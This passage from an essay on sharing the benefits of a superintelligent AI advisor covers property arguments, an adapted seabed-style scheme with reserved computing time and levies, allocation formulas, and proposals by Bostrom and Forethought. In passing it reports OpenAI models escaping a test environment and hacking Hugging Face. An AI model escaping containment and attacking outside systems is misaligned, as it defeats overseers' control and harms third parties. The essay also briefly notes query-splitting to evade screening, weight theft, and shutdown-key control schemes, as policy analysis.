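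A second objection is that money might do more good than technology. A family in Niger may need a well more than a chatbot. The reply is that rich countries could already have transferred enough money and have not, so it makes sense to use whatever means are available. That is a sensible reason to share the advisor's benefits, but not to give the family answers if it would prefer cash.

### The builders' case

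The builders can start from John Locke's argument in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people own what they produce by working on things that nobody owned before. Locke added a condition, now called the Lockean proviso, that they must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick adopted a weaker form, under which taking something is wrong if it leaves others worse off than if they had stayed free to use it.

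Nozick gives the example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick thought the researcher wrongs nobody, even if patients die without the drug, because they can still buy the same chemicals and are no worse off than if he had never been born. Similarly, training an advisor on public text leaves all that text available to others, so on this account its builders owe the islanders nothing.

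The proviso does put some limits on the builders, and Nozick describes several that could matter:

- **Scarce materials.** Nobody may acquire the whole supply of something necessary for life if that leaves others worse off. A builder could probably buy every advanced chip, because chips exist only because companies made them. It could not buy all the drinking water in a region to cool its machines.
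- **Dependence.** The owner of a desert water hole may not charge what he likes if all the others dry up. If hospitals stopped training specialists because the advisor was better, and the operator then tripled its price, patients could end up worse off than if the advisor had never existed.
- **Time.** A patent should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the invention. If a rival would have found the same drug eight months later, the operator should have exclusive rights for about eight months.

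The Chamberlens would mostly meet this standard. Other surgeons could buy the same metal, mothers were no worse off than if the family had never lived, and the secret did not stop Palfijn from inventing forceps himself. Anyone who thinks the Chamberlens still did something wrong must believe that people can owe help to strangers they have not harmed.

According to the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, Locke himself recognised a right to a share of other people's plenty in times of great need. She also argues that labour may entitle someone to more goods but not to impair other people's access to the common. That limit matters if AI damages the stock of knowledge it came from. Williams reports that Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models because so many were unacceptable, and that scientific publishers put out more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles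 in 2025. Careless users did much of this harm, and a superintelligent advisor might help repair it. But a builder who relies on Locke still has to accept some responsibility for the state of the common.

The builders can also appeal to desert. Engineers worked for years on the advisor, and investors could have lost everything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that both groups deserve a return, perhaps a much larger one than anyone else. They reject only an exclusive right to benefit. They point out that property restricts everyone else, so an owner has to explain how his work could create duties for people who never agreed to them. This is a good argument against a patent, which stops others from using an idea, but it is less effective against secrecy, because an operator that keeps an idea secret doesn't forbid others from discovering and using it themselves.

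The argument from incentives depends on whether investors would still pay for an advisor whose gains they had to share, not on what anyone deserves. Suppose an advisor costs $100 billion, has a 30 per cent chance of working, and would earn $500 billion if it did. Investors would receive $150 billion on average, or $120 billion if they had to share a fifth of the earnings, so they would probably still go ahead. If they had to share half, they would receive $75 billion on average and lose money.

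So incentives limit the share, in this example to less than a third, but do not rule one out. The limit is looser for a very profitable invention. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would be enough to pay every person $40,000 a year. Volvo's example is less helpful here because a car company can give away a seat belt design and still sell cars, while an AI company may have nothing else to sell.

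### What each argument supports

Most of these arguments support a claim to benefit, but few establish how large the benefit should be. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that builders owe everyone "something significant", but they allow that ordinary sales may be enough if prices do not keep people out. A government could therefore accept their argument and still offer poor countries only a cheap subscription.

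Support for a say in how the advisor is run is weaker and comes mainly from the risk argument and the encyclical. A country that wants a vote would have a stronger case if it cited the danger it faces rather than the books its citizens have written.

| Argument | A minimum | A proportionate share | Access | A vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of knowledge | Yes, for anyone who contributed something | Yes, with more for larger contributors | Only as one way to repay the debt | No |
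| Common ownership of the Earth | Yes, on Risse's view | An equal share of resource values, on Steiner's view | No | At most a say over natural resources |
| Universal destination of goods | Yes | No fixed share | Yes | A voice, but not necessarily a vote |
| Risk without consent | Yes, for everyone exposed | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Only as a form of compensation | Yes, because some people would refuse the risk |
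| Right to science | Yes, up to a decent life | No | Yes, when nothing else meets the need | No |
| Luck of birthplace | Yes | Yes, with more for people with worse prospects | Yes, if it improves their prospects | No |
| Labour, desert and incentives | Only in great need, on Locke's view | The largest share goes to the builders | On the builders' terms | No, the builders decide |

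## What would a common heritage scheme for the advisor look like?

If contributors accepted that they owed other countries something, someone would have to turn that obligation into rules about computing time, money and control. The seabed regime is a natural place to start. The illustrative scheme below adapts the seabed rules one at a time and does not come from any treaty or government. Some of the rules work better for computers than they did for mines, and others hardly work at all.

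### Reserved computing time

Under the Convention, a mining applicant gave up half of each site to the Enterprise or developing states. The operator of an advisor could similarly give up part of its query capacity. Suppose its computers supply 1,000 identical units a year, each equal to nearly nine hours of their full capacity. Contributors would keep 500 units, and non-contributors would get the other 500.

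Computing time is much easier to divide fairly than a mine site. The seabed negotiators needed divide-and-choose because the two halves of a site always differed. If units of computing time are identical, the parties can divide them by counting.

The operator could still cheat by making the units unequal. It might reserve only the hours when its own customers are asleep, or answer the reserved questions with an older model. Non-contributors could guard against bad hours by choosing between two timetables drawn up by the operator, but they would need inspectors to check the model, since a client may not be able to tell which model wrote an answer.

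Giving up half is also a heavier burden for an operator than for a miner. A seabed applicant gave up half of a site it had surveyed but did not own, whereas the operator would give up half the output of a machine it had paid for, much like a 50 per cent tax on revenue. As with the $100 billion advisor described earlier, sharing half could leave investors with a loss. A real scheme would have to reserve much less, perhaps a tenth, or charge non-contributors a fair price for their units.

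The waiting period would also have to be shorter. A site can stay reserved for the Enterprise for 15 years, but idle computing time is lost, so units that no country had booked would have to go back to the operator within days.

The most serious problem is that some states could not use the time reserved for them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone". A health ministry also needs electricity, an internet connection, and people who can check an answer and act on it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 per cent of people were online in 2023. Skilled people also tend to leave. In 2022, only about a fifth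 of the AI researchers who had trained in India were still there.

A superintelligent advisor would remove some of these obstacles, though it could not run a drug trial or lay a cable. It could explain its answers in plain Swahili and help an official phrase a better question, so a country might need fewer experts to use the advisor than to build AI of its own.

### A public operator

A public operator could fill the role of the Enterprise and use the reserved units on behalf of countries without data centres or specialists. Its staff would help a ministry turn a vague worry about maize yields into a precise question and then test the answer in the field.

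A common heritage scheme probably could not afford to build its own advisor. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. States never raised the money for even one seabed mine, which would have cost a tiny fraction of that amount.

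A cheaper public operator would buy time on someone else's advisor or run a copy under licence. Like today's Enterprise, it would depend on finding a willing partner. A small office with 50 good agronomists, doctors and engineers might still be more useful to a poor country than a large block of computing time that nobody there knew how to use.

### A levy on revenue

The equivalent of seabed royalties would be a levy on the operator's revenue. If the operator sells $40 billion worth of answers a year, a 5 per cent levy raises $2 billion. As Dennis and colleagues observe, money is more flexible than computing time because a government can spend it on the advisor or on something else.

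But an operator can avoid a levy on sales by keeping the advisor for its own use. If it stops selling answers and uses the same computing time to design its own drugs and chips, its revenue from answers falls to zero, although it may be earning more than before. A seabed miner had less opportunity to do this, because metals have a market price, whereas most of the advisor's answers would not.

One remedy is to charge for computing time instead. If 500 units bring in $40 billion, a charge of $4 million a unit would raise the same $2 billion, whether the operator sold the answers or kept them. This would be easier to audit, but the rate would be the same for a question about a minor crop disease as for one about a profitable new drug, which would give the operator another reason to neglect the crop disease.

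The Convention also provided help for developing countries whose mines lost business to seabed mining. An advisor could do similar harm to countries that export office work, such as accounting or customer support. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI may erode many poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. The levy could fund compensation, but the Convention's other remedy, a limit on production, would make little sense for an advisor, because limiting its answers to protect some accountants would also make people wait longer for medicines.

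### Sharing the weights

For an advisor, the closest equivalent to the 1982 rule on forced sales of mining technology is a duty to sell the public operator a copy of the model weights at a fair price.

The requirement to sell technology is the hardest part of the scheme to apply to an advisor. A mining company that sold the Enterprise a nodule collector would gain a competitor but keep its own collectors and site. An operator that sold its advisor's weights would hand over nearly everything that made its service valuable, and the buyer could make further copies at almost no cost. A fair price might therefore be close to the value of the whole company, which no public operator could pay, and a much lower price would amount to confiscation.

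The Enterprise could also return a machine or lose its licence to use it, but nobody can reliably take back a copied file.

### Dividing 500 units among three states

Once the operator had set aside the 500 units, non-contributors would have to divide them among themselves. Take three invented states, none of which helped build the advisor. State A has 100 million people and an average income of $60,000. State B has 200 million people and an average income of $6,000. State C has 1 million people and an average income of $3,000.

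The simplest rules are equal shares and shares by population. A third rule sets shares in proportion to each state's population divided by its average income, as in the simplest of the Authority's formulas. A then scores 1,667, B 33,333 and C 333, so their shares are about 4.7, 94.3 and 0.9 per cent.

The table adds two more rules. The International Seabed Authority's geometric mean (2022) uses the square root of each score. Forethought's rule would distribute half of a common share equally among countries and half by population.

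| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 166.7 | 166.7 | 166.7 |
| Population | 166.1 | 332.2 | 1.7 |
| Population divided by income | 23.6 | 471.7 | 4.7 |
| Geometric mean | 84.5 | 377.8 | 37.8 |
| Half equal, half by population | 166.4 | 249.4 | 84.2 |

Dividing computing time equally among countries gives each person in C 200 times as much as each person in B, only because C has fewer people. It also gives countries a reason to split up. If B became two countries, each of the four states would get 125 units, so the two halves of B would have 250 between them instead of 167.

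Shares based on population treat people equally, whichever country they live in. But they ignore poverty, so A gets as much per person as B, though A is ten times richer. C gets 1.7 units, or about 15 hours a year on the whole machine. To run a calculation that takes the whole machine a week, C would have to save its share for more than 11 years.

Dividing by income favors countries that are both populous and poor, so B gets almost everything. C is poorer than B and gets twice as much per person, but its 4.7 units are only about 41 hours a year, so it would wait four years for its week-long calculation. The geometric mean gives C more time, enough for almost two such calculations a year, but like equal shares it would give B an incentive to split.

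A small payment is still worth something, but 41 hours of computing time may be useless for a calculation that needs 168. The scheme could guarantee every state 20 units, enough for one week-long calculation a year. That would take 60 units for three states, but 3,860 for all 193 members of the United Nations, nearly four times the machine's whole capacity. Small states would have to pool their units and agree on questions. Several Pacific island states, for example, might all want to know how to protect a reef.

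C could also sell its units. At $80 million each, the price in the levy example, 4.7 units would bring in about $377 million, or an eighth of C's national income. The price would probably fall once non-contributors had 500 units to sell. The contributors would be the most likely buyers, and they could end up with the whole machine again, as a mining contractor can regain a reserved site under the 1994 Agreement. C might be content with that, but it would have exchanged an access claim for a benefit claim.

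None of these rules depends on what a country wants to ask. If C had discovered a new strain of malaria, 100 units for C might do more good than 100 for B, including for people in B. A formula is harder to manipulate than a committee that judges questions, but it cannot account for the value of a particular question.

### What existing proposals give outsiders

Researchers have proposed several ways to share advanced AI. The proposals below do not depend on the common heritage principle, and most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any work a person can. An advisor that only answers questions would be narrower, but the same arrangements could apply to it.

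In 2023, Ho and colleagues outlined a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI for people whom the market served badly. They based it partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines in poor countries. These people would get fairly priced access to the AI and help with education and infrastructure, but no fixed share of anyone's revenue. The Collaborative might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accepted certain safety rules. Ho and colleagues were unsure whether it would help poor countries more than other kinds of development aid.

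*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a single international project that would share its benefits "equitably among participating member states". As with the Moon Agreement, a country that did not join would have no claim to the benefits.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, preferred to let people anywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI, which would entitle them to profits and votes. In his example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. A country that contributed nothing would own no shares unless a charity or an aid agency bought some on its behalf.

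Bostrom defended worldwide share ownership as fairer than the likely alternatives. He compared them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. He put the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the US government took over AGI and gave every American an equal stake, the figure would be about 0.96, because about 96 per cent of humanity would have nothing. The comparison is reasonable as far as it goes, but 0.90 is still extremely unequal, whereas an equal claim for every person would give a figure of 0.

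Forethought set out a more detailed plan, which it described as a best guess. The United States and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would found a joint project to build AGI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Later investors could buy 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", whether or not they had invested.

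To be in good standing, a country outside the project must not attack the project's members or train very large AI models without permission. In return, it would get part of the profits, the right to buy access to the project's released models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that broke the rules would lose these benefits and be unable to trade in AI products.

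The same three states can illustrate the difference between buying shares and receiving them. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and later pays out $100 billion a year. Under Bostrom's model, each state invests 1 per cent of one year's national income. Under Forethought's model, they invest nothing, and all 193 UN members are in good standing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of shares under Bostrom's model | $60 billion | $12 billion | $30 million |
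| Annual payment | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $3 million |
| Payment per person | $60 | $6 | $3 |
| Annual payment under Forethought's plan | $88 million | $151 million | $27 million |
| Payment per person | $0.88 | $0.75 | $27 |

Under open investment, payments rise with wealth, so each person in A gets 20 times as much as each person in C. Under Forethought's plan, C does very well for its size because half of the common share is split equally among countries. But most people in the world would get about a dollar a year, so the plan would change their lives only if AGI earned far more than $100 billion.

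Outsiders would have almost no say under Forethought's plan. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the governing board. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together the founders would hold 67 per cent of the votes, so they could outvote everyone else on any subject.

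A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), explains why. If AI advanced quickly enough, the first AGI project might in effect become a world government. Giving each country one vote would give about 100 small states at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. If each person had a vote instead, a country could gain control by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought also did not want to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

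These are fair objections to particular voting rules, but they do not justify denying outsiders an effective vote. On the seabed Council, for example, investors and developing states can each block many decisions. If the project might become a world government, outsiders would have more reason to want a vote, because a share of the profits would not protect them from bad decisions.

Dennis and colleagues compared sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the proceeds, but did not recommend a single scheme. One way to share the proceeds is the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold. Dennis and colleagues left open whether countries should receive equal shares or shares by population, and recommended starting with low-risk measures such as internet cables and specialised tools for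 health and farming.

They also raised the possibility that sharing schemes are unnecessary. By early 2025, people in most countries could already use the leading chatbots or download models nearly as good, and the price of using AI was falling quickly. If a superintelligent advisor spread in the same way, C could buy what it needed. The case for reserved capacity depends on the best advisor staying scarce or expensive, or on its operator refusing some customers.

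The proposals differ most in which claims they would satisfy:

| Proposal | Benefit claim | Access claim | Governance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed rules, translated | A share of a levy | Reserved units | Seats on a council |
| Ho and colleagues | Training and infrastructure | Fair prices, with conditions | Possible for members, but no voting rules |
| Bostrom | Profits for those who buy shares | As ordinary customers | Votes for those who buy shares |
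| Forethought | Part of 10 per cent of the equity | Paid, for released models | Almost none |

### The security objection

The main objection to wide access is that a superintelligent advisor could help people do terrible things, such as make a virus more contagious or shut down a power grid. The more people who can use it, the more likely one of them means harm. Dennis and colleagues add that the victims could be anywhere, and that poorer countries would have fewer resources for coping with an attack.

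Theft of the weights would be worse still, because a thief could remove the safeguards and ask anything. A single theft might undo the precautions at every other site, and every extra copy makes theft more likely. If each site that holds the weights has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing them to theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 39 per cent with 50 sites and 86 per cent with 193.

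An international staff could add to the danger. Bostrom asked how a project with employees from nearly 200 countries could prevent espionage, particularly if some had diplomatic protection. The seabed regime never had to solve this problem, because sending a geologist to work at its headquarters in Jamaica doesn't put lives at risk.

The objection is a strong argument against giving every country the weights, but a much weaker one against sharing anything else. An operator can pay a levy without revealing how its model works. It can also publish the recipe for a malaria drug after experts have checked that the recipe is safe.

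Clients can use the advisor without seeing its weights by sending questions to a model that stays on the operator's computers. The operator can limit what they may ask or change. Dennis and colleagues recommend this approach, known as structured access, at least at first. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that two countries' AI systems could develop a vaccine together without revealing sensitive genetic data, using methods that let each side compute on information it cannot see.

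Keeping the weights closed does not remove every risk. An attacker could split a dangerous question into 20 harmless-looking ones and send them from several accounts. A rival could collect millions of answers and train an imitation on them, a problem Ho and colleagues recognised in 2023. The operator could limit how much each client may ask and keep records of the questions, but a country with 472 reserved units would be hard to limit. A government could also spend its share of the levy on a dangerous AI project of its own.

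Paying for an advisor also doesn't make a country trustworthy. A contributor's army could misuse the advisor as easily as a non-contributor's, and might have better access to it. Security is therefore a reason to screen everyone's questions, including those of the countries that own the advisor, but not a reason to let contributors keep all the revenue.

### Dependence on the operator

A scheme that shares answers and money but not weights leaves outsiders dependent on the operator. If C's hospitals came to rely on the advisor and C then voted against a contributor at the United Nations, the contributor could threaten to cut off C's access. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received the benefits.

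Screening deepens the dependence, because the operator must be able to read a question, or let a machine read it, to check whether it is dangerous. C might be asking how to negotiate with one of the contributors over fishing rights, where the advice has positional value and the question alone would reveal C's plans. An access claim is worth little on such subjects unless someone independent does the screening.

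Defenders of wider sharing can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues describe it as an important safety measure that has also entrenched an inequality many countries increasingly resent. Contributors could likewise cite real dangers to justify a permanent monopoly, and outsiders would struggle to tell which restrictions were necessary.

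Some proposals include technical protections against a powerful member. Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds agreed. Bostrom described data centres that keep running only while enough countries send a coded signal. If 30 countries held keys for sending the signal and the data centres needed 20 signals, any 11 countries could shut them down by withholding theirs.

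A scheme could give some of those keys to non-contributors. That would be a real governance right, and it might discourage the operator from cheating them. But a key can only stop the advisor. If the operator cut off C, shutting down the advisor would not reopen C's hospitals. It would also harm every other country that relied on the advisor for answers or medicines, so C's allies might hesitate to do it.

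Other benefits are harder to take away. The public operator could stop future payments and answers, but published recipes would stay public, C would keep the money already in its bank, and engineers the operator had trained would keep their skills. A poor country worried about being cut off might therefore prefer published recipes for ten medicines to a larger allowance of private questions.

C would still need new advice in an emergency. As a compromise, the public operator could hold the weights of an older model and run them on its own computers. If the main operator withdrew its service, C could then use advice that was a few years out of date. But an old model that was already superintelligent could still help someone design a weapon, so the compromise would be safe only if defences had improved faster than thieves' chances of stealing the weights.

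## Would the states and companies that control advanced AI accept it?

No treaty requires an operator to reserve computing time, pay a levy or publish a drug recipe. A common heritage scheme would therefore need the consent of the companies that own the best models and of the governments that regulate them, chiefly the United States and China.

### What developing countries have asked for

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The UN set up the Dialogue partly to ensure that the benefits of AI are "shared by all". The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and its co-chairs produced a summary rather than a treaty.

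Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It asked for training, technology transfer, and fair access to data and digital infrastructure, with "innovative voluntary financing" to pay for them. At a preparatory meeting in May, the Group of 77 (2026) had also asked for affordable access to computing power and to foundational models, the large general models that developers adapt for particular uses. It insisted that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI.

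The Group did not call AI common heritage or claim a share of AI companies' revenue in either statement. It was bolder in the earlier talks on technology transfer, when it used the language of heritage. Voluntary financing is much weaker than a seabed royalty, because a donor can stop giving at any time.

The Group did not explain its caution, but two reasons seem likely. It speaks jointly with China, which has leading AI companies and little reason to invite claims on them. Its members also want full respect for national sovereignty, and a government that insists on controlling its own data and networks cannot easily demand common ownership of someone else's.

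In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a policy research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, asked governments to make technology transfer mandatory. It also wanted them to treat training data as a "sovereign resource", so that developing countries could control their national data and benefit from its use. Countries took the same approach to plants in 1992. Treating data this way would let countries sell it, but would earn nothing for a country whose data nobody wants.

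Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made the proposal closest to the seabed model. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reported that they called for "a global facility for public compute", in which a central hub would coordinate research centres for scientists from developing countries. Like the Enterprise, the facility would do for poor countries what they cannot afford to do alone. The networks also wanted rich countries to accept heavier duties than poor ones, but they do not speak for any government.

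UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He promised to present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, and said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a training network, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund and the network would help countries that contributed nothing to AI, but would not give them a right to what the leading companies earn.

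### Whether any state has called AI common heritage

No state appears to have formally called AI the common heritage of mankind. One of the 163 delegations in Geneva may have used the phrase in a speech, but governments usually say only that countries should share the benefits. Cambodia's Office of the Council of Ministers published a statement from the Shanghai conference expressing hope for benefits "across all nations". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit stressing the need to narrow inequalities and help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

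President Xi Jinping of China came closest to accepting the doctrine in a speech in Shanghai, where he described AI as "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). That is the first step of the tree of knowledge argument, but Xi did not say that humanity owned AI or that developers owed humanity a return. He promised that China would provide "international public goods relating to AI".

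Those goods include 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional organisations, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. In diplomacy, a public good is roughly something that one country supplies for the benefit of others. Economists would not call a training place a public good, since a place given to one student is unavailable to another and China can choose whom to admit. Because the supplier decides how much to give, recipients cannot demand a share as the owners of a common heritage could.

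The offer is also small. A thousand places a year would give each of the Group of 77's roughly 130 members seven or eight.

### What the United States and the companies have said

In March 2024 the United States proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI whose aims included promoting equitable access. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus (Sullivan 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States gave up little by supporting the resolution, because it was not binding.

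On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said that whoever masters the technology first wins (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He would leave oversight to the US Department of Justice (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

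Trump rejected international control but did not mention royalties or reserved computing time, which a president could in theory accept without it. But his administrations have resisted the common heritage principle for both the Moon and the seabed, and it is hard to imagine him accepting it for data centres in Virginia.

The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the UN Security Council. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei had already called on companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators full access to their labs. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman and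 Elon Musk supported him, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought fears about AI were overblown.

These companies want more outside scrutiny than their government does, but none of their requests would give Malawi money, computing time or a vote. A company can let inspectors into its laboratory and still keep all its revenue. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman and Amodei also warned that AI might fall into the wrong hands. An operator could cite that danger to refuse access.

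According to a South Korean news report, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), President Macron of France suggested that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that none had to be a vassal of the United States or China. If the contributing countries published the model, a country that had paid nothing could use it too, provided it had enough chips.

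### How the bargaining position has changed since 1982

In 1982 seabed mining was unproven and the nodules lay outside every state's territory, so mining companies wanted secure title. Developing countries could help grant or refuse it.

An AI company does not need anything similar from them. American law protects a data centre in Texas, and the company can keep the model weights secret. It already has customers, so its investors can judge whether the business will work without a treaty.

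Delay also favours the leading AI companies now, because each year of talks gives them another year of revenue and another generation of models. Developing countries lost little by waiting in the 1980s, because nobody was mining the deep seabed.

A treaty on AI would also need to offer powerful states something they want, as the Convention did with its rules on navigation. Shared safety rules are the obvious candidate, but the US government has just rejected international control of AI.

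Private ownership is another obstacle. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reported that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked for 2022. He saw a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Governments have legal power over companies but fear driving innovation abroad, while the companies have the technology and strong incentives to move fast.

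A company's consent would not be enough either, because a government that can stop a company from selling a model at home could also stop it from reserving computing time for Malawi. Roytburg reported that the US administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### The 1982 objections today

Most of the objections that industrial states raised in 1982 would be at least as strong against a claim on a superintelligent advisor:

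| Objection in 1982 | Now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies would have to sell their technology | Much stronger | A copy of the weights is worth nearly as much as the business, and a thief could misuse it |
| Miners create the value of the nodules | Stronger | People made the advisor, and its builders own the chips |
| Small states could outvote large ones | Stronger | The votes might concern weapons as well as metals |
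| Amendments could bind the United States without the Senate | Unchanged | The Senate must still approve treaties |
| Companies would pay for a competitor | Weaker | A public operator would probably be a customer |
| Limits on production would protect exporters | Weaker | The Group of 77 has not asked for one |
| Liberation movements might share the benefits | Weaker for money, stronger for access | An armed group could ask the advisor for military help |
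| The rules would set a precedent | Stronger | Industrial technology is one of the things governments feared the precedent would reach |

The argument about who creates the value has changed most. Developing countries could answer Malone that the miners were taking something that wasn't theirs, but that reply doesn't work for an advisor's chips. The best substitute is to argue that the advisor was built with public knowledge, which is a weaker reply because the builders did not take that knowledge away from anyone.

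The objection to voting is less one-sided than the table suggests. A country that mined nodules badly would mainly have damaged the ocean floor, while a badly controlled AI system can harm people anywhere. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. The greater danger gives the builders more reason to keep control and everyone else more reason to demand a say.

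### What non-contributors could offer or withhold

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI. He wants every country to close its market to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Countries could also threaten to exclude companies in order to obtain a share of the benefits of advanced AI.

Suppose an operator sells $100 billion of answers a year. Non-contributing countries buy $15 billion of these, from which the operator keeps $9 billion after running costs. Those countries threaten to shut it out unless it pays them 5 per cent of its worldwide sales. The operator would rather pay $5 billion than lose $9 billion. But if countries accounting for half of the $15 billion abandon the threat, the operator has only $4.5 billion to lose, so it refuses to pay.

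Every government would be tempted to abandon a threatened boycott, because boycotting would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of the advisor. A large market such as India could perhaps bargain alone, but if Malawi accounted for $10 million of the operator's sales, losing them might matter little to the operator.

Competition between suppliers may help more, since a country can use it without organising a boycott. Lean cited an analysis by the RAND think tank, which found that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to the major platforms' websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. These figures may understate China's share because they exclude people who run downloaded models on their own computers. A country that can credibly threaten to switch suppliers can ask for lower prices or more training. But it would be bargaining as a customer, and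 would lose its advantage if one company's advisor became much better than the others.

Countries cannot take back text that companies have already copied, but they can withhold new data, such as hospital records or crop trial results. A company that wanted to design a malaria drug might pay well for records from African clinics. But a country that withholds its data may get worse answers about its own diseases and crops.

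The civil society networks pointed out that the Global South supplies minerals, land, energy, water and cheap labour for AI. These suppliers have some bargaining power, especially where a mineral comes from only a few countries. But a mining country needs its export income, and buyers can stockpile the mineral or look for substitutes. Workers who label training data are easier to replace, and an advisor might eventually label the data itself.

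A site for a data centre may be worth more. A country with surplus hydroelectric power might agree to host a tenth of the advisor's computers in return for 2 per cent of their time. In the earlier example, those computers would supply 100 of the 1,000 units, so the host would get two units, or nearly 18 hours a year on the whole machine. It should sign the contract before construction starts. Afterwards it could threaten to tax or close the data centre, but a builder that expected such threats would go elsewhere. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reported the civil society networks' estimate that American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. A host can therefore rarely get many builders to compete for its site.

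A declaration that the advisor was legitimate would be worth less to its builders than a seabed title was to a mining company. Promises from other countries about their own behaviour could be worth more to the builders than the declaration. If the builders want common testing standards, they need other countries to adopt them, because otherwise a reckless company could move to a country without them. They might also want other countries to promise not to train dangerous models or shelter people who steal model weights.

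In September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, which shows some demand for common rules. Finland and Norway led the declaration, and most of the countries were European. The United States and China did not join. Promises also matter most from countries that could otherwise do harm. One from India, which could plausibly train a dangerous model, would matter more than one from Malawi, which cannot afford to train one.

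These kinds of leverage could produce useful contracts, but the terms would depend on what each country had to offer. Common heritage is supposed to entitle people to a share even if they have nothing to trade.

### Why a builder might share anyway

Some sharing would cost an operator little. It could publish answers it already had, and if its machines were idle at night, it could use them to produce new answers and sell those to poor countries at low prices. It would have to stop richer customers from buying at the same prices, but drug companies already face that problem.

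Some sharing would also protect the builders. If the advisor designed a treatment for a new strain of tuberculosis, providing it free in Malawi would make the strain less likely to reach Boston. If it found a flaw in software that hospitals use everywhere, and only the contributors' hospitals were told, attackers could still break into other hospitals and use them to reach the contributors' own.

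A government might also share its AI to gain allies. Xi's offers of training places and weather warnings could persuade countries to adopt Chinese technology, and the United States could respond with offers of its own. Poor countries might receive more from this rivalry than from an appeal to common heritage. But the aid would probably depend on the donors' interests, so a country with a useful port or a seat on the Security Council could do better than a poorer one without either.

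Finally, the people who run a company may think that sharing is right, which may be why Volvo let its rivals use its seat belt design. Shareholders can object to generosity on a large scale, so a founder's plan to share is more likely to be carried out if the company commits to it while the profits are still uncertain.

### The case for expecting revocable access

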